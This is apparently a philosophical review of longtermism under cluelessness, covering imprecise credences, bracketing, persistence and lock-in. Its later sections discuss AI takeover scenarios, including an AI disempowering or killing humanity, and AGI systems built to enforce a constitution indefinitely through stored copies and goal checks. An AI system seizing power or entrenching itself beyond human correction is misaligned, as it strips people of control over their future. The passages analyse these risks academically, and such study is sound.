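Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that longtermism survives whether or not credences should be precise. They concede that there is little objective evidence for the probabilities they use, but say that a credence can be unreasonable even if no watertight argument refutes it. One of their examples is spending to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Suppose someone expects only 10¹⁴ future people, puts the risk at 0.001 percent, and thinks that a billion dollars would remove just 0.001 percent of it. The spending then saves

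10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives,

or 0.001 lives per $100. Nets at $4,500 per life save about 0.02. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of credences unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable representor would include it, though they are less sure of that.

This may be a good answer to someone who thinks the benefits of such work are tiny. But the clueless donor worries that the effects might be harmful, and every figure in the example assumes that they are good. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success no more likely than the opposite. Even if success is more likely, the harm from failure could outweigh the benefit from success. Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill are much too confident, given how little anyone knows about the long-term effects of our actions.

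Greaves and MacAskill also consider unawareness. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever thinking of the benefits of science. They accept that we may be in a similar position, but argue that this doesn't require a new theory of choice. An agent can give some probability to a catch-all for the possibilities they haven't thought of, and must choose using the assessments available at the time. Kollin and colleagues reply that nobody has a principled way to set that probability. Unawareness is therefore a reason for a wide representor, even if the theory of choice stays the same.

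Perhaps the best part of Greaves and MacAskill's case is what they call "meta-options". Suppose no project aimed at the far future looks better than bednets today. Research might still be likely to uncover one that is much better, and if later governments or donors would act on the findings, funding that research could have a higher expected value than buying nets. Society could also put money in a fund and wait. They note that risky investments returned about 7 percent a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Even a 90 percent chance that some government misuses the fund within a century is equivalent to a risk of only about 2 percent a year. To show that we can't influence the far future, a critic would have to rule out these options too.

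But research and savings also have long-run effects, and the donor may be clueless about those too. DiGiovanni points out that research usually settles the questions that are easiest to study, while the overall verdict may depend on the harder ones. Publishing the results could also encourage someone to push for a bad version of a policy, or draw money away from something better. In the numerical example above, the research was free, harmless and sure to settle the matter, but real studies of population are none of these. Lewis accepts that research could fail. If each new consideration reversed the last without end, Lewis would treat the question as simple cluelessness and be roughly indifferent.

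DiGiovanni nevertheless favours some research, especially into how to choose when beliefs are indeterminate. In the meantime, people can use other moral considerations to decide between the options that maximality leaves open. For example, many moral views include a duty to address ongoing atrocities, which DiGiovanni sees as a reason to work on ending factory farming.

### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

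The donor may not need other moral considerations if a smaller set of consequences can guide the choice. Bracketing means basing a choice on the effects one is not clueless about and setting the others aside. Kollin and colleagues think common sense recommends this in the donation case. Bracketing differs from giving less weight to later effects, because some early effects are harder to assess than some later ones.

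Bracketing has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers the people affected one at a time. If the functions in the representor rank the options differently for someone, the donor leaves that person out and compares the totals for everybody else. In the donation case, the nets are better for the child at risk of malaria, and Make-A-Wish is better for the child with a wish. The functions rank the options differently for future generations, so the donor leaves those people out. That leaves 10 units for the nets against 1 for Make-A-Wish, so the donor should buy nets.

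Top-down bracketing uses groups whose combined welfare gives a clear comparison, and which nobody else can join without making that comparison unclear. If at least one of these groups favours an option and none favours another, the donor should choose that option. Here the only such group is the two children, so the comparison is again 10 against 1.

Kollin and colleagues argue against the bottom-up version using a case where the two versions give different verdicts. The welfare of three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, depends on some event, and the agent's credence in that event covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

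| Option | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 (total 11) | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 (total 11) |
| B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 (total 20) | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 (total 20) |

Option B produces 9 more units in total than A whatever happens. But A is better for Ben if the event happens and B is better for him if it does not, and for Cal it is the other way round. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves both of them out and chooses A because it gives Ann one more unit. Top-down bracketing chooses B because the comparison is already clear for all three together, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it. They considered using bottom-up bracketing only when the overall comparison is unclear. But if we add a fourth person whose prospects are obscure enough to make it unclear, this version chooses A again, even though B is still clearly better for Ann, Ben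 and Cal together.

Neither version always gives an answer. Suppose A would benefit only Ann, and only if the event happens, while B would give Ben an equal benefit only if it does not. A is clearly better for Ann and B for Ben, so neither person is left out, but some of the functions still give A the higher total and others give B.

### How to divide up the people affected

In the table, treating Ben and Cal as one household would make bottom-up bracketing choose B, since their combined total is 20 under B and 10 under A. Regrouping can also change the result in the donation case, under both versions of bracketing. Suppose we group people by country, and all the future effects of the nets fall in the country that receives them. That country's expected total is anywhere from −60 to 15 with the nets and 5 without them. The comparison is unclear, so the donor leaves out the whole country, including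 the child whose life the nets would save. Make-A-Wish then wins, with a total of 1 against 0 for the nets.

Kollin and colleagues want the divisions to be fine enough to avoid this kind of result. They suggest short episodes in a person's life or, for the far future, small regions of space and time. Our acts affect who will be born, and it is hard to say which option is better for someone who will exist only if we choose one of them. Using regions helps avoid that problem. But fine divisions are what made bottom-up bracketing go wrong with Ben and Cal, and Kollin and colleagues give no independent rule for how fine the divisions should be.

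Top-down bracketing also gives an odd result when we add to the table a twin of Ann's with the same welfare as hers. It chooses A for Ann and Ben alone, and A for Cal and the twin alone, but B for all four together. Kollin and colleagues accept this because Ben and Cal provide a clear reason to choose B only when we count them together.

### Rankings that go round in circles

Both versions can rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Here is their example, again with credences in the event that cover the whole range:

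| Option | Dan | Eve, if the event happens | Eve, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether X or Y is better for Eve, so only Dan counts, and X ranks above Y. Only Dan counts between Y and Z too, and Y ranks above Z. But Z is better for Eve than X either way, and she gains more than Dan loses, so Z ranks above X. The ranking is circular because the comparisons don't all count the same people.

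Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose rather than of what is better. When all three options are available, they suggest excluding one only if another beats it and everything it beats. This rule permits all three.

Losing out over a series of choices is harder to avoid. Suppose an agent who has X can swap it for X⁻, which is slightly worse for both Dan and Eve. If they refuse, they can swap X for Y, and if they refuse that too, they can swap X for Z. Bracketing favours Z over X, so the agent foresees that refusing Y would lead to Z. It favours Y over Z, so they also foresee that refusing X⁻ would lead to Y. Because bracketing favours X⁻ over Y, they accept X⁻, which is worse than the X they could have kept by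 refusing every swap.

To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first discard any plan that involves choosing an outcome that is clearly worse in total than another still available. This rules out taking X⁻, because the agent could wait for Z, and also rules out keeping X to the end. Of the remaining options, Y and Z, bracketing then selects Y. The agent avoids the pointless loss but turns down X⁻ for Y, even though bracketing ranks X⁻ above Y. Kollin and colleagues think this is acceptable because comparisons of total welfare should come first whenever they are clear. They are less sure about choices in which the agent could gather information, since their rule may fail to recommend research that would make a comparison clear. This is a real drawback if Lewis is right about the value of such research.

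The most serious objection, in my judgement as a matter of argument, would need no circles at all.

Kollin and colleagues consider an objection from Hedden, who argues that when it is unclear which option is better for someone, the reasons on each side are not exactly balanced, so a small benefit to somebody else need not decide the choice. In the donation case, bracketing lets a difference of 9 units between two children decide the choice while effects many times larger remain unresolved. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection begs the question, since on the bottom-up version of bracketing a person whose prospects are unclear provides no reason either way. That view is consistent, but their main argument for bracketing is that it gives intuitive verdicts in cases of cluelessness, so someone who doubts those verdicts has little reason to accept it.

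### From bracketing to neartermism

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours neartermism, the view that altruists should choose by the nearer, better understood effects of their acts. Imprecise credences alone do not support this view, because they leave neartermists without guidance as well as longtermists. Bracketing generally excludes people in the far future from the comparison, because we are clueless about what would be best for them, but includes at least some people alive today.

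If a campaign to prevent a catastrophe in the far future has no clear benefits for anyone, bracketing ranks it below giving one sick child a treat, however much might be at stake.

The inference also depends on near-term effects being clear enough to count, and some are not. Clough's worry about foreign-funded health services concerns patients alive now, so a donor who cannot tell whether nets help or harm those patients must leave out the effects on them too. Kollin and colleagues claim only that we are usually more clueless about later effects. Longtermists can therefore resist the conclusion by finding acts whose distant effects are clear, and many look for such acts among attempts to influence lock-in.

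## Whether lock-in escapes cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill think we can predictably influence the far future without being able to forecast it. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they consider the hypothesis that effects wash out: the expected difference between two acts fades so fast that near-term effects decide which is better. Greaves had already rejected the idea that actual effects die away, but expected effects still might, because good and bad possibilities can balance. She and MacAskill accept that this happens in some decisions but deny that it happens with every option open to society.

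*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) makes an exception for acts that affect which persistent state the world enters. A state is persistent if the expected time before the world leaves it is extremely long. The paper compares our situation to a golf ball blown around a green by gusts of wind. The ball rolls back and forth, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. Human extinction is one persistent state, and survival is another, though less secure. If extinction is worse, making it less likely improves the far future in expectation, and we don't have to predict what happens in any particular century. For example, the paper cites Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could cut the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. If we expect 100 trillion future people, that is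 equivalent to saving 50 million lives at $400 each.

### What lock-in is

Lock-in might provide other persistent states besides extinction and survival. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition from *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). A feature of civilisation is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The feature need not stay the same. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but which country had won could still make a lasting difference.

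MacAskill says an effect must meet three conditions to answer the washing-out objection: it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, it will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future. The definition of lock-in doesn't include the third condition. It concerns how much uncertainty remains after an event, not whether the result is good or whether anyone could have known beforehand how to bring it about.

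The mechanism MacAskill describes in most detail relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and makes all military and police robots obey it. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret what they wrote.

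Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation. Digital error correction would preserve its goals exactly, and a majority vote among many AI systems would remove random drift. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it depends on giving AI systems the intended goals, which remains an unsolved problem. An institution could also keep its goals while the value of what it does changes. Wei Dai, a commenter, suggests that a civilisation committed to maximising pleasure might accept a faulty argument for a new way of producing it, and end up producing something else. Finnveden broadly agrees.

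MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average, so he is estimating how much this century will settle, not how far anyone can influence the result. If a fair coin toss in 2090 were going to decide the entire future, the variance would fall to zero that day, but nobody could improve the odds beforehand.

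### How long an effect lasts

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives a model of how persistence affects expected value. Suppose an act raises by p the probability that the world will be in some good state a thousand years from now. After that, random events occur at an average rate of r per year, and each puts the world into the state or takes it out, whatever came before. Once one of these events has happened, the act no longer makes any difference. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If being in the state is better by v per year, and we ignore any final limit on how long civilisation can last, the act's expected long-run value is

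p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = p × v / r.

The average wait for the first such event is 1/r, so this is the change in probability times the yearly value times the average duration. Some of the events are catastrophes that end a good state, while others produce the good state anyway, as when a new intelligent species evolves after humans die out. So an effect lasts only if both the state and its absence are persistent.

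Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on health programmes that provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humans stay on Earth and live about as well as they do now, preventing extinction is better only if erasing events happen less often than about once in 80 million years. If they settle other star systems, the events only need to be rarer than about once in 7,400 years.

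These inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Tarsney also finds that a small credence in more favourable inputs is enough to put extinction prevention well ahead. But most of its expected value may then come from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and Tarsney is uneasy about relying on those.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that most acts have large lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Some studies find persistent effects, for example of the African slave trade on social trust, but such findings are rare and many are controversial. Where an act might have a lasting effect, Thorstad thinks the possible benefits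 and harms will often largely cancel out because we have so little evidence about either. For example, the Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still hard to say whether that was for the better.

MacAskill replies that past instability is a poor guide to the future. Rulers have lost control because they died, because they could not choose their successors' values, and because new technologies and rivals upset their plans. AGI could remove most of these causes. Thorstad's evidence therefore counts more against attempts to reform institutions by ordinary means than against AI-enforced institutions. But no historical record shows that AI-enforced institutions last, so the case that they would rests on the engineering argument.

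### Why persistence does not settle the sign

But suppose some states would last. In an example with invented numbers, an act brings a near-term benefit of 5 and also changes the probability of such a state, worth 1 a year. That change ranges from −0.001 to +0.002 across the probability functions in the agent's representor.

| Average duration of the state | Long-run effect | Total |
|---|---|---|
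| 1,000 years | −1 to +2 | 4 to 7 |
| 1,000,000 years | −1,000 to +2,000 | −995 to 2,005 |

If the state lasts 1,000 years, the act is better than doing nothing on every function. If it lasts a million, the act is disastrous on some functions, and the maximality rule permits either choice. The agent becomes clueless once the duration passes 5,000 years, despite knowing no less about how the act affects the probabilities. The longer duration raises the stakes without settling whether the act is better or worse than doing nothing.

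If the change in probability were between +0.001 and +0.002, greater persistence would only make the act better. An agent with a precise credence would also get an answer, and one who brackets could set the long-run effect aside and act for the sake of the 5. Everyone else still needs to know which way the act shifts the odds and which of the possible states is better. Tarsney mostly takes both for granted. He notes in a footnote that p can be negative, but adds that nobody would consider an act as a way of bringing about a state unless they thought p was positive, which is what a clueless donor has difficulty judging.

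### Extinction

Asteroid detection is perhaps the best example of an act that shifts the odds in a known direction. Thorstad, who is sceptical about most other cases, accepts that it may be an exception, because astronomers have good evidence about impacts and a good record of long-range prediction. But some people worry that detecting asteroids will encourage research on deflecting them, and that the deflection technology will be more dangerous than the asteroids.

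Other cases are much less clear. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, imagines a nuclear war with a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity. If people survive, they are so shaken that they reduce the risk of extinction from 2 percent a century to 1.9 percent for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's overall chance of lasting that long rises from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. Schwitzgebel means the example to show how easy it is to invent such stories and how hard it is to evaluate them.

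It is also unclear how much better survival would be than extinction. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. If both chances are one half, our part of the universe would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75 percent less than if nothing could replace us, assuming the replacements were as good as we are. If they were more than a third better, preventing extinction would be harmful in expectation, because a three-quarters chance of a future worth more than 4/3 as much as ours is better than the certainty of ours.

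Schwitzgebel describes a scenario in which the next billion years go best if humanity peacefully dies out. Suppose each year on Earth is worth 1 with humans, 0.01 with only other species, and 0.005 after a human-made catastrophe. The total is then about 5 million if we destroy ourselves in 10,000 years, and 10 million if we stop reproducing now. On these figures, a chance of about half a percent that humanity would survive the full billion years, rather than destroying itself, is enough to reverse the result. Schwitzgebel replies that we should also count the chance that a better and less destructive species would replace us.

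Even without a replacement, survival is better than extinction only if the future is good on balance. Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), supposes that we know nothing about whether it will be. By the principle of indifference, every good future is then as likely as an equally bad one, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive now. But on five of six estimates, a $250 billion programme against pandemics would cost more per year of life saved than GiveWell's top charities, which Kruus estimates save a year of life for $100.

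Tarsney thinks the good and bad possibilities are unlikely to balance almost exactly. Kruus's own discussion also gives reason to doubt that they are perfectly symmetric. Most people seem to have lives worth living, while many biologists and philosophers think that wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, and nobody knows how digital minds would fare. These considerations are not symmetric, so this looks like a case of complex cluelessness.

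Kruus also considers partial ignorance. If the future holds 10¹⁶ years of human life, a 50.1 percent probability that it will be good is enough to make the pandemic programme better than GiveWell's charities on most of the estimates. Kruus concludes that the case for reducing extinction risk is robust to this kind of uncertainty. That may be right for someone with a single credence. But if a donor's representor runs from 49 to 52 percent, the size of the future population makes the expected value of survival very high on some probability functions and very negative on others.

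### AI takeover

MacAskill argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. So anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, not just that some civilisation is better than none. He suspects that most readers do believe this. But he sees no strong reason why we could justifiably make that comparison yet have no view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

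MacAskill is arguing against people who think that extinction and AI takeover are the only long-run outcomes we can assess. Someone who is clueless about American and Chinese dominance could use the same comparison to doubt that we can assess a takeover. If all human-led futures were much more like one another than like an AI-led one, that might help answer this doubt. But MacAskill argues that human-led futures probably vary dramatically in value too. This supports his claim that it matters which of them we get, but makes it harder to be sure that they are better on average than what an AI would build.

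It has also been hard to tell which acts make a takeover less likely. In 2021, Greaves and colleagues named OpenAI as an example of an organisation working to give AI the right values, but Thorstad uses it as an example of how such efforts can backfire. Effective altruists had invested at least $30 million in OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful about safety. They came to doubt the company's commitment, and lost their places on its board after a dispute in late 2023. Thorstad suggests that their money may turn out to have paid for dangerous systems. This makes it more plausible that work on AI safety could do harm, though one case does not show that it does harm on average. Mogensen's doubts about projects aimed at the far future depend on the possibility of harm.

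### Global dictatorship

We can more easily say which state is better when the alternative is one person ruling the world. MacAskill argues that people who manage to seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and therefore more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator can avoid hearing opposing moral arguments, and a world under one person's control loses the benefits of bargaining between people with different values. MacAskill concludes that the long-run effects would probably be particularly bad. No equally good reasons seem to support the opposite conclusion.

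A donor can accept this and still be clueless about a particular act, because most acts affect the odds of more than two states. MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help rulers keep power and also reduce the risk from biological weapons. Suppose a surveillance programme lowers the probability of extinction by 0.002, and raises the probabilities of a free civilisation and of a permanent dictatorship by 0.001 each. If extinction is worth 0, the free civilisation 1 and the dictatorship −d, the programme changes expected value by 0.001 × (1 − d), which is positive if d is less than 1 and negative if d is more. The donor therefore has to know how bad the dictatorship would be, not just that it would be bad. A safeguard that stopped anyone from seizing total power and left the other probabilities alone would avoid this problem. Such safeguards are probably the best candidates for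 acts with a clear long-run sign, if any exist.

### Keeping options open

Perhaps we can put off deciding which future is best. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society on track to reach a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. For example, the country leading in AI might pause development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed longer to think. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasted a year, after which the parties would negotiate again. At each step, the decision-makers would only need to see that more reflection is worthwhile.

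This requires less knowledge than choosing a final state, but someone must still believe that people will choose better after reflecting and that the delay won't give an advantage to somebody worse. MacAskill describes a similar process in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. One commenter objects that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself be a gradual form of lock-in. The commenter also points out that a government's wish to keep power can stay constant, while people who stop to reflect may change their minds about whether to continue.

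Openness may also be unstable. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, argues that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. Keeping the future open might therefore require lasting rules against closing it. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default but thinks some kinds, such as permanent protection for human rights, could be good. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. A donor who opposed every form of lock-in would oppose these protections too, so even a policy of keeping options open depends on judging which options are worth keeping.
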